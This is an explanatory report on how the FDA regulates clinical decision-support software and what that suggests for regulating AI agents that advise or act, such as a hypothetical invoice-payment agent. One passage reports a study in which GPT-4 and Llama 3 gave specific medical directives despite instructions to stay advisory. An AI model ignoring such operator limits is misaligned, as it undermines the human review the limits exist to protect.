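# What regulators of AI agents can learn from medical decision-support software

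## How medical device agencies regulate software, and what an AI agent is

Under medical device law, public agencies check health products before sale and monitor them afterwards. The law developed around physical objects such as pacemakers and X-ray machines, but it now also covers much software, including more than 1,600 products that use artificial intelligence (AI). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the agency in charge in the United States. Most of the AI software it oversees gives information to a doctor or nurse, who then decides what to do, but a few products have begun to perform some of the actions themselves. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software, and they raise many of the same questions well outside medicine.

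### When software counts as a medical device

US law defines a device mainly by its purpose. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, quoted in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, says an instrument, machine or "similar or related article" is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. Another clause covers products that affect the body's structure or function by non-chemical means, a requirement that excludes most drugs. The FDA applies the definition to software that runs on an ordinary phone or server with no medical hardware.

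The legal term for a product's purpose is intended use. FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online questionnaire for developers, defines it as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from the company's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A disclaimer therefore may not help a company if the product's design and sales pitch contradict it.

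The same code may or may not be a medical device, depending on its purpose. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, give the example of a tool that transcribes a doctor's notes. If it only transcribes, it would probably escape FDA oversight, but if it also suggests diagnoses or treatments, those functions could be a medical device. The FDA tells developers to go through its questionnaire once for each function, so some functions of a product can be a medical device while others are not.

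This is practical for regulators because an agency can establish a product's purpose before anyone is harmed and without analysing its code. But the maker has a lot of influence over what that purpose is. Sandalow and colleagues report that some developers avoid explicit medical claims, or present their products as wellness tools, to stay outside the FDA's reach. They also report that consumers may not realise that nobody has reviewed these products. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

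A health-related product can escape the rules in two other ways. First, Congress has excluded several categories of software from the definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them: administrative support for a health care facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the storage and display of certain data, and some software that advises clinicians. Second, the FDA can use enforcement discretion, announcing that it will not apply the rules to a product that is legally a device. Sandalow and colleagues mention weight logs and medication reminders as typical cases.

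Enforcement discretion is the FDA's own choice, so the agency can withdraw it. An exclusion is set by statute, but the law lets the health secretary return a function to FDA oversight by formal order, after public comment, if the secretary finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA puts each product that meets the definition into one of three classes. Class I is for low-risk products, such as tongue depressors. Class II is for moderate-risk products, including most AI software. Class III is for products that sustain life or could do serious harm. Makers in every class must register with the FDA, list their products, run a quality system and report adverse events.

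The class largely fixes how a product gets to market. Most Class I products and some in Class II go on sale with no prior FDA review. The others generally take one of these routes:

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II, where a similar device is already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device, the "predicate" | 1,553 |
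| De Novo | New kinds of device of low to moderate risk, with no predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under controls that the FDA sets for the new type | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 |

The counts come from Mesko (2026), *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. They total 1,614 devices, 96% of which came through 510(k). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that a study of the FDA's list through the end of 2025 found the same share, 1,376 of 1,430. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology.

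The FDA's list has grown fast. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 42 authorisations in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025. The FDA's list is also incomplete, because the agency compiles it by searching public summaries and device codes for AI-related terms and can miss a product whose summary leaves them out.

To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any differences in technology must raise no new kind of question about whether the device is safe and works. The FDA usually decides on a 510(k) application within 90 days. Its goal for a De Novo request, which has no predicate, is 150 review days. A successful De Novo device can then serve as the predicate for many later 510(k) applications.

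In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app, on the basis of its similarity to an earlier product, or "predicate", called d-Nav. UpDoc tells adults with type 2 diabetes how to take their insulin, under a plan set by their own clinician. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the same intended use, users and settings for both products, and its comparison table gives the range of supported insulins as the difference. The entries under "clinical studies" and "non-clinical performance" are both "not applicable", though the FDA did examine usability studies with patients and clinicians, along with the software's risk analysis and test records. Requiring less new evidence is sensible, provided that the predicate was sound and the new product really does the same job.

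Makers can ask the FDA to exempt a type of Class II device from 510(k) review, and in September 2026 the agency turned down such a request for radiology AI. The Australian company Harrison.ai had proposed a partial exemption for makers that already had a related device cleared, according to the Taiwanese news report *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026). In return, those makers would have kept monitoring their products after sale, published information about them and trained users. The FDA replied that neither the petition nor the public comments had shown premarket review to be unnecessary. Four kinds of radiology software, including programs that help detect cancer and programs that flag urgent findings, still need that review.

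The European Union and the United Kingdom also start from the maker's intended purpose and sort devices by risk, but a certification organisation, usually a private company, checks most devices above the lowest class. The EU calls these organisations notified bodies, and the UK calls them approved bodies. Public authorities designate and supervise them. Once it has its certificate, the maker puts a conformity mark on the product, CE in the EU and UKCA in Great Britain, which also accepts CE-marked devices.

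### Software that advises clinicians

Clinical decision support is software that gives patient-specific information or recommendations to help with a medical decision. It includes reminders, standard sets of orders for a given condition, summaries of a patient's data and lists of possible diagnoses.

A drug-interaction alert is about the simplest kind of decision-support software. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin. The software compares the new order with the patient's medication list, finds the pair in a table of known interactions, and shows a warning before the order goes through. The doctor can change the drug, adjust the dose or dismiss the warning. The training organisation CITI Program lists such alerts among the functions that typically count as supporting a clinician's judgement. They can stay outside device law if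 they also pass the rest of the legal test.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that becomes more dangerous the longer treatment is delayed. Software that scores sepsis risk takes in heart rate, temperature, blood results and other data as they arrive, calculates the patient's risk, and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. According to DocNotes (2026), a personal blog that went through the FDA's current guidance, software that detects sepsis from real-time data is regulated.

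A person has to act on what either program shows, since neither treats patients itself. But the law handles them differently. It applies a four-part test that depends largely on what kind of data the software uses and whether a clinician can independently check the reasons for a recommendation.

### A decade of rule-making

The four-part test comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. The FDA had long regulated decision-support software that met the definition of a device, and the Act removed some of that software from the FDA's authority.

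In 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on software that learns. Under device law, regulators assess a product at one point in time and expect it to stay much the same, so a significant change generally requires a new application. This works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker retrains every few months. The agency proposed that makers describe planned changes in advance, in what it called a predetermined change control plan. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, notes that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020. Congress did not write them into statute until 2022, and detailed guidance came later.

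On 28 September 2022, almost six years after the Cures Act, the FDA issued final guidance on which decision-support software the Act had excluded. Critics thought the agency had read the exclusion too narrowly. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, warned that the guidance could discourage developers from building useful, low-risk AI into electronic health records.

The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a further version on 29 January. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, another law firm's note, finds that the January text is more detailed than its predecessor and provides for more enforcement discretion. The Congressional Research Service lists the new guidance among several steps it calls "somewhat deregulatory". Like most FDA guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is still a set of recommendations that bind neither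 companies nor the agency. A company may take another approach if it satisfies the statute.

The latest document is the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026. It covers risk, testing before sale, monitoring afterwards and, more briefly, agents. According to a consultancy's account, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it contains 26 numbered questions, on which the agency took comments until 19 October. On the paper's web page, the agency stresses that it is for discussion only and proposes no change of policy. Covington notes that years passed between the 2019 paper and the guidance that grew out of it, and suggests that formal rules for generative AI could be similarly far off.

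That pace matters for anyone who takes medicine as a model. Although the FDA had a statute, an expert staff and an industry used to regulation, it needed most of a decade to work out what a few sentences about advisory software meant, and the products changed in the meantime.

### What an AI agent adds to a model

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If someone asks it whether an invoice looks right, it produces an answer, and that person decides what to do next. An AI agent is a system built around such a model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, usually by using other software. In a typical design, the model receives a goal and picks a first step. Ordinary program code carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. This repeats until the model marks the task as complete or reaches a limit.

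The surrounding system adds planning, tools and memory to the model. Planning means breaking a goal into steps and revising them when something goes wrong. Tools are other programs the agent can operate, such as a database, a calculator or an email account. Some tools let the agent change things outside itself, for example by sending an email, altering a record or moving money. Memory is a record of what the agent has done and learned, kept within a task and sometimes between tasks.

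*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical scan to show how an agent differs from a model that handles both images and text. The model can interpret the scan and write a report. An agent may also outline a lesion with a specialised program, fetch the patient's records and the relevant clinical guideline, and combine all of it in a workflow that someone can trace afterwards.

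Developers use the word "agent" loosely, so the reviewers judged each system by what it did. A system qualified if it pursued a goal over several steps and had at least one mechanism such as planning, tool use, memory or revision in response to feedback. The reviewers screened 1,649 records and provisionally included 557 studies. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small panels of experts. Other regulators therefore cannot yet learn much from medicine about agents in routine use, but medicine has longer experience with the software that preceded agents.

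A system can meet the reviewers' definition without changing anything in the world. An agent that searches a patient's records, consults a guideline and writes a summary has planned and used tools, but a person still has to act on the summary. A system's ability to act is separate from its sophistication, and probably a more urgent concern for regulators, because a simple program with access to a bank account can do more damage than a sophisticated one that only writes memos.

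### Why decision support is the natural precedent

Decision-support software began by advising, and some of it is moving towards acting. With UpDoc, an insulin-dosing app, the clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings by voice, text or a connected glucose meter, and the software works out each instruction from the clinician's settings. The app is still advisory in the strict sense, because the patient has to take the insulin, but the clinician no longer has to approve each adjustment.

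UpDoc's maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". Its task is narrow, and according to the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles only the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The FDA's decision summary refers to a conversation service named "UpDoc Agent" but does not mention language models. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. That statement is hard to reconcile with the maker's claim unless the department does not count devices whose language model plays no part in dosing.

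Agents outside medicine are also moving from advice to action, often with fewer limits on what they may do. For example, a hypothetical manufacturing company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and installs an agent to check them. The agent reads the supplier, amount and bank account from each invoice and looks up the matching purchase order and delivery record. If something doesn't match, the agent decides what to do next, and may search old correspondence or write to the supplier. It also keeps notes for later months, such as that a particular supplier always bills for freight separately.

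The company can run this agent in two ways. In the advisory version, the agent puts a proposed payment in a queue, and a clerk in the accounts department releases it or sends it back. In the acting version, the agent instructs the bank itself. Both versions can use the same model and code and make the same mistakes up to the last step, and they may differ only in a single permission in the company's banking software. A clerk who notices a wrong proposal loses a few minutes dealing with it, but if the agent makes a wrong payment itself, the money may go to a fraudster's account and never come back.

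Device law covers neither version, and wouldn't even if the customer were a hospital, because paying suppliers is administrative support, which Congress has excluded. A regulator of such agents would also face a more severe form of the intended-use problem. The maker might sell the product as a general office assistant and never mention payments, and the customer might then connect it to the bank.

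## Deciding whether software advises or acts

US device law separates advice from action with the Cures Act's four-part test, now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software that meets all four criteria is not a medical device, so its maker can sell it without going through the FDA. Software that fails any of them remains a device. None of the criteria sets a level of accuracy, so a program's accuracy doesn't determine whether it passes.

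The FDA explains how it reads the criteria in its guidance of 29 January 2026. This version corrects the one of 6 January only by deleting leftover references to urgent decisions. Much of the guidance is examples, including 32 kinds of software that remain devices.

### The four criteria

Under Criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment that takes measurements from the body. The FDA defines a pattern as a series of repeated measurements, so the readings of a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, while one blood glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information. A program that takes a radiologist's written report of low bone density and lists possible follow-up steps meets this criterion, but one that examines the image itself and lists possible diagnoses does not,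 even though it also produces only a list.

The FDA's stated reason for this criterion is that it has long regulated software that interprets images and signals. There is probably also a practical reason, which is that a doctor can judge whether a written finding supports a recommendation, but hardly anyone can check a file of genetic variants by eye.

The line between one measurement and many is unclear. The FDA counts five consecutive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart monitor and hourly oxygen readings as patterns, but it lets software use a lung patient's average daily step count. The 2026 guidance adds that occasional vital signs, such as those a nurse takes at separate visits, generally do not form a pattern. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), an article by the law firm Polsinelli, finds that this does little to clarify the line between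 a single reading and a continuous stream.

Criterion 2 limits the software to displaying, analysing or printing medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines and published studies. The FDA means the kind of information that clinicians can discuss with each other or with a patient, and its relevance to the patient's care must rest on well-understood and accepted sources. Software fails if it bases its advice on data that nobody has yet tied to the disease. A program that matches a patient's high blood pressure to the current treatment guidelines meets this criterion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a slide presentation by two FDA officials, describes a program that does not. It summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis, but uses information that nobody can trace to accepted sources.

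Criterion 3 comes closest to the everyday difference between advising and deciding. The software must support, or give recommendations to, a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA takes this to mean that software may inform or influence a decision but may not replace or direct the clinician's judgement. In the agency's view, software that gives a "specific" output or directive does not meet the criterion. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat is acceptable, but a sepsis alarm amounts to a specific diagnosis and so fails, even if the program uses only ordinary medical records and no live signals.

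Criterion 4 requires that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of what the product is for, what data it needs, and how its developer built and tested it. The software should also show the clinician any missing or unusual data for the patient.

The FDA classifies two of its example programs differently because of these disclosures, even though the programs could use the same method and be equally accurate. Both search a database of clinical studies to rank approved drugs for a patient. The cancer program supplies the full study reports, notes how strong each study is and identifies those that best match the patient, so it is not a device. The depression program leaves out the full reports and does not identify the closest matches, so it is a device.

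Generative AI has particular trouble meeting this criterion. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), a paper on legal liability for misdiagnosis, argues that a language model's explanation of its advice is more output, not a record of how it reached that advice. It adds that the model's citations may be invented, or may be real but fail to support the claim, and a clinician would have to look up each one to find out. This objection is serious if "basis" means the model's internal reasoning, but weaker if a clinician can check the recommendation directly against a guideline and the patient's record. The FDA's text partly supports each view, because the agency wants clinicians to see the sources and to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. Covington points out that the agency did not explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria.

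### Why software for patients stays outside the exemption

A program that gives its recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, however simple it is, because the statute's criterion 3 covers only recommendations to a health care professional and criterion 4 covers only review by that professional. The FDA counts as a health care professional anyone whom a state or other body licenses, registers or certifies to provide care, so nurses, dentists and physical therapists qualify as well as doctors.

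The exemption in effect replaces the agency's review with the user's. In its examples of software that passes, the FDA assumes that the user has enough time and training to assess the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. Most patients lack that training. A program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose fails criterion 3 because its user is a patient, and criterion 4 because the patient needs the answer at once.

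The FDA still chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk patient apps, under policies separate from its decision-support guidance. Early drafts of that guidance would have treated some software that helps patients make decisions the same way. *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, a set of FDA slides (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022), confirms that the agency dropped this policy of non-enforcement from the final text. According to Covington, the 2026 revision did not restore it for patients.

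### What changed between 2022 and 2026

According to Covington's *Unpacking FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022), the FDA's draft guidance of 2017 and 2019 barely discussed criterion 3, and most companies took it to cover a broad range of outputs. The final guidance of September 2022 was much stricter. Under it, a program failed criterion 3 if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list, calculated a patient's risk of a disease, or supported an urgent decision.

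The agency's reason was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the 2022 text, which Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reprints, the FDA argued that people are more likely to accept a single answer than to weigh it against other information, and that urgency makes this worse. But as Covington observes, the policy seemed to require developers to list options for every situation, even if only one made clinical sense.

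In 2026 the FDA adopted enforcement discretion for some software that gives a single specific recommendation. The agency still holds that such software fails criterion 3, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy covers, for example, a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. It also covers a program that recommends either conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon for a patient with chronic back pain. The same program for sudden back pain after an accident remains a regulated device, because the patient may need immediate care.

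This distinction is easy to miss. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's note, describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially "non-device", although it is legally still a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find the choice puzzling because the FDA could have read criterion 3 more broadly, with the same result for developers.

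The FDA also dropped its blanket statement that risk scores fail criterion 3, and it now tolerates some of them. Its main example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. The program uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a protein linked to heart strain. As it stands, it fails only criterion 3, and the FDA leaves it alone. Two small changes would each bring it back under regulation:

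- If the program also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction, it fails criteria 1 and 2, according to Faruq and Deoras.
- If it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it fails criterion 4, because the clinician probably has too little time to review the basis for the score.

The example is useful because the program stays nearly the same while only the evidence behind it or the time left to think changes. But it leaves a lot open. Gonzalez and Newberger ask what prediction period would be long enough. The FDA tolerates a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it gives no rule for the periods in between. It also classes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as supporting urgent decisions, without mentioning any period. And a risk score isn't really an "option", so it fits awkwardly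 under a policy for cases where only one option is appropriate.

The third change concerns automation and time pressure, which the FDA used to weigh under criterion 3 and now weighs under criterion 4. Gonzalez and Newberger think this makes no practical difference, because urgent software already counted as a device. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* suggests instead that software with fairly specific recommendations for acutely ill patients might no longer count as a device. The FDA's examples do not support this, since programs for stroke, sepsis and heart attack remain on its list of devices.

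The agency also relaxed its advice on disclosure. In 2022 it asked for a summary of the software's logic or methods. It now accepts a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and warns developers against overloading clinicians with information. This helps companies with complex or secret algorithms, but it could leave clinicians with less to check.

### The dispute over both versions

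Critics of the 2022 guidance said the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. The CDS Coalition, a group that includes software developers, clinical societies and health care providers, petitioned the agency in February 2023 to withdraw it. The petitioners accused the agency of attempting an "end run around" the Cures Act, according to RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*. MedTech Dive reported that they wanted the FDA to accept software that gives a single recommendation and to stop treating urgency as decisive. McCarty (2023) reported in *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* that the law professor Barbara Evans filed another petition that July.

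The critics had a strong case about criterion 3. Its text mentions neither a minimum number of options nor urgency, and Covington says the FDA seemed to rely a good deal on Congress's use of the plural "recommendations". The objection to considering urgency at all is weaker, because criterion 4 requires that the clinician is not meant to rely primarily on the software, and a clinician with no time to think has little else to rely on. The FDA moved urgency to criterion 4, where the wording best supports its policy. Its evidence is still thin. Cooley notes that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with one aeronautics paper from 2004. The next section covers better experiments.

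Some disliked the stricter rules, but MedTech Dive found that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing heart algorithms, considered the 2022 guidance helpfully clear. Both were working on products that were plainly subject to regulation.

The 2026 version drew complaints about procedure and safety. The FDA issued it without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. The earlier process was not much better on the disputed points. The FDA received 67 comments on its 2019 draft, but the limits on single recommendations and risk scores appeared only afterwards, in the final 2022 version. Medtech Insight's *Petition Argues FDA's CDS Software Guidance Violates The Law* reports that the coalition also challenged that version on procedural grounds.

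Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, expect that many generative AI tools that probably needed FDA authorisation before could now reach clinics without it. Both pieces appeared within ten days of the change, so their claims about its effects are forecasts. The underlying worry is still sound, because under criterion 4 the FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies to the user, but no one at the agency checks those studies before exempt software is sold. HIT Consultant reports that the patient-safety organisation ECRI told a congressional subcommittee in April 2026 that transparency in these tools is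 vital for preventing automation bias.

*The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearHealth, calls the revisions useful but modest. It also mentions that Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who announced them, has since resigned. His successors can keep or drop the enforcement discretion.

Enforcement may matter more than either text. Corso, Kim and colleagues argue in *Bridging the gap* that hospitals know some of the decision-support software they use falls under FDA oversight, but that vague rules and light enforcement allow existing practice to continue. They propose making public which decision-support software is in use. That would also be a sensible first step for a regulator of AI agents, which can't tell whether developers are applying an exemption correctly without knowing which products rely on it.

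### The same test for an AI agent

The FDA has not yet adapted the test to agents. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper partly overlaps with the decision-support criteria. In the discussion paper, the FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they take several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. Industry wants to keep the current boundary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) insists that "device" should not include software outside the statutory definition.

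With the medical terms removed, the four criteria could read as follows. An agent is advisory only if all of them hold:

1. It works from material that the person making the decision could read and judge without it.
2. That material has an accepted bearing on the decision and comes from sources the person can trace.
3. It gives recommendations to someone with the training and authority to decide, and leaves the decision to that person.
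4. That person has the information and the time to check each recommendation, and does not mainly rely on the agent.

Two of these criteria need adjustment outside medicine. Criterion 1 has to depend on whether a person can understand the data unaided, rather than on its file format, because a scanned invoice is an image but any clerk can read it. Criterion 3 relies on professional licences, which most office workers do not have. A regulator could instead require the company to name who may release payments, and up to what amount.

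The hypothetical payments agent shows how the restated test works. Suppose a supplier bills a company for 500 parts at $10 each plus $200 for freight, a total of $5,200, but the delivery record shows that only 480 parts arrived. The company could pay $5,000 for the 480 parts and freight, pay the full bill and ask for a credit, or hold the payment until the supplier explains.

**The agent lists options.** The first version of the agent shows the clerk all three choices, next to the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record. It passes criterion 3 because the clerk makes the choice, and criterion 1 because the clerk can read every document. Criterion 2 is harder to meet because the agent keeps its own notes, such as that this supplier always bills freight separately. If it gives that note as the reason for accepting the $200, the clerk can't tell whether the note is right. A link to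 the contract or to earlier invoices would let the clerk check. The outcome depends on criterion 4, which this version passes if the documents are there and the clerk has time to look at them.

The agent may also email the supplier about the missing parts, which is an action even if paying remains the clerk's job. The FDA's practice of judging each function separately helps here. Comparing documents can count as an advisory function even though sending emails fails criterion 3. A regulator might reasonably use enforcement discretion for routine queries, but not for emails that accept a new price or new bank details.

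A developer also has to make sure that an agent meant to list options keeps doing so. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this with GPT-4 and Llama 3 in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. They told each model to support clinicians without giving specific directives, then presented it with five kinds of medical emergency, five times each. GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in every response, and Llama 3 did so in 52%. The advice was clinically appropriate, but it was the kind that makes software a medical device. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a regulator should still ask for test results before it accepts that a written instruction keeps an agent advisory.

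**The agent drafts payments for one-click approval.** The second version prepares a single payment, which the clerk releases by pressing a button. This would always fail criterion 3 under the FDA's 2022 reading. Under the 2026 reading, the result depends on the invoice. If the invoice, order and delivery record agree, the only appropriate option is to pay in full, and a regulator could tolerate a single recommendation. For the invoice with 20 missing parts, there are three reasonable options, so a single draft of $5,000 fails criterion 3 and does not qualify for this exception.

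This version may fail criterion 4 even for the matching invoices. The company receives 10,000 invoices a month, or about 476 per working day. If one clerk handles them all in an eight-hour day, each gets about a minute. That may be enough to compare three totals, but not to find out why a supplier's bank account has changed. The FDA asks whether the user has sufficient time, but its examples involve urgent decisions rather than large numbers of ordinary ones. A regulator of agents would have to consider both. The same product could then count as advisory at a company with ten clerks but not at a company with one, which is a problem for any rule that a developer must satisfy before sale.

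**The agent pays.** In the third version, the agent instructs the bank itself. It fails criterion 3 because it makes no recommendation to anyone, so the quality of its data and explanations no longer matters. It also fails criterion 4, since nobody reviews the payment before the money leaves. A manager watching a dashboard doesn't change this. Goodman and Morgan compare that kind of oversight to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

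| Version | Criteria 1 and 2: usable, traceable material | Criterion 3: recommendation to a person | Criterion 4: time and means to check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists options | Passes if the clerk can trace the agent's notes | Passes | Passes if the documents are at hand; decides the case | Advisory |
| Drafts one payment | Same | Fails, but tolerable if only one payment is appropriate | Depends on workload and deadlines; decides the matching invoices | Advisory for some invoices at some companies |
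| Pays | Same | Fails; decides the case | Fails | Acting |

### Redesigning a product to stay outside the rules

Developers will adjust their products to whatever line a regulator draws. Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, writes that many makers of electronic medical records deliberately limited their software's features to avoid costly and uncertain regulation. He argues for lighter regulation and doesn't name particular products, but his claim is plausible because one extra feature can turn unregulated software into a medical device.

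For the payments agent, the simplest redesign is to add an approval button to the version that pays. The developer could then add an "approve all" button, or have each payment go out after an hour unless the clerk objects. The clerk would formally be in control either way, but with the timer, the money would move even if the clerk were away. A regulator could deal with the timer by treating the agent as acting if a payment goes out when nobody does anything. That test wouldn't catch an "approve all" button, which would have to fail criterion 4 instead.

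A developer could also disguise a single recommendation as a list. The agent might put its recommended payment at the top, already selected, above two options that no sensible clerk would choose. The FDA accepts ranked lists under criterion 3 and has no rule about how plausible the lower entries must be, which is a good reason not to rely on the number of options. Criterion 4 is harder to satisfy with cosmetic changes, provided that the regulator examines how clerks use the product as well as its screens and manuals.

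Splitting the product would help the developer less if the regulator judges each function, because a payment tool sold separately from the invoice checker would still count as acting. The general office assistant that a customer connects to the bank remains a harder case.

A regulator should want some redesigns, such as showing the source documents beside each proposal or removing the agent's permission to make payments in the banking software. Removing the permission is especially reliable because it works even if the model ignores its instructions.

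The test can also discourage useful features. Suppose the developer wants to add a fraud detector that monitors thousands of transactions and produces a score no clerk could work out by hand. Under criterion 1, the whole agent might lose its advisory status, so the developer could leave the detector out and sell a less safe product. A regulator could avoid this by allowing such a detector in an advisory agent if the detector can only hold payments for a person to review.

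## Checking that human review is a real safeguard

The fourth criterion lets a clinician's review replace the regulator's if the clinician has the sources and the time. To test whether such review catches mistakes, researchers have given clinicians wrong advice.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference material. The researchers gave half the doctors the model's unaltered recommendations and gave the rest versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

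Blinded assessors scored diagnostic accuracy at 84.9% for doctors given sound advice and 73.3% for doctors given flawed advice. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. They worked in fairly favourable conditions, with over 12 minutes per case, recent training and no obligation to use the AI. Only half of the flawed-advice group's cases contained errors, so accuracy on those cases probably fell by more than the averages suggest.

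Every doctor in that trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. An earlier American experiment can, because it also tested clinicians without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a model with a systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points.

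Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated, so the results do not carry over directly to practice.

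AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller study from July 2026 in which a commercial product had a similar effect. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the product's help. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. When the AI wrongly marked something as suspicious, however, readers were better at recognising that there was no cancer than they had been alone.

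Eye-tracking partly explains this, as the readers looked slightly less at the cancers the AI had missed. The same pattern would be a problem for human review of agents. A clerk may well question a payment that an agent marks as doubtful, but the costly errors are more likely to be among the payments it approves without comment.

### Whether explanations, sources and lists help

Explanations are supposed to help clinicians catch such errors. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, about half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the AI's predictions. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the biased models, and the difference from the group without explanations could easily be due to chance. Some of the explanations made the fault almost obvious, because they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University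 of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Written reasoning did better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked alone. The other three each saw a different form of GPT-4 output, which was either a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Only the step-by-step group was clearly more accurate than the radiologists working alone, by 12.2 points.

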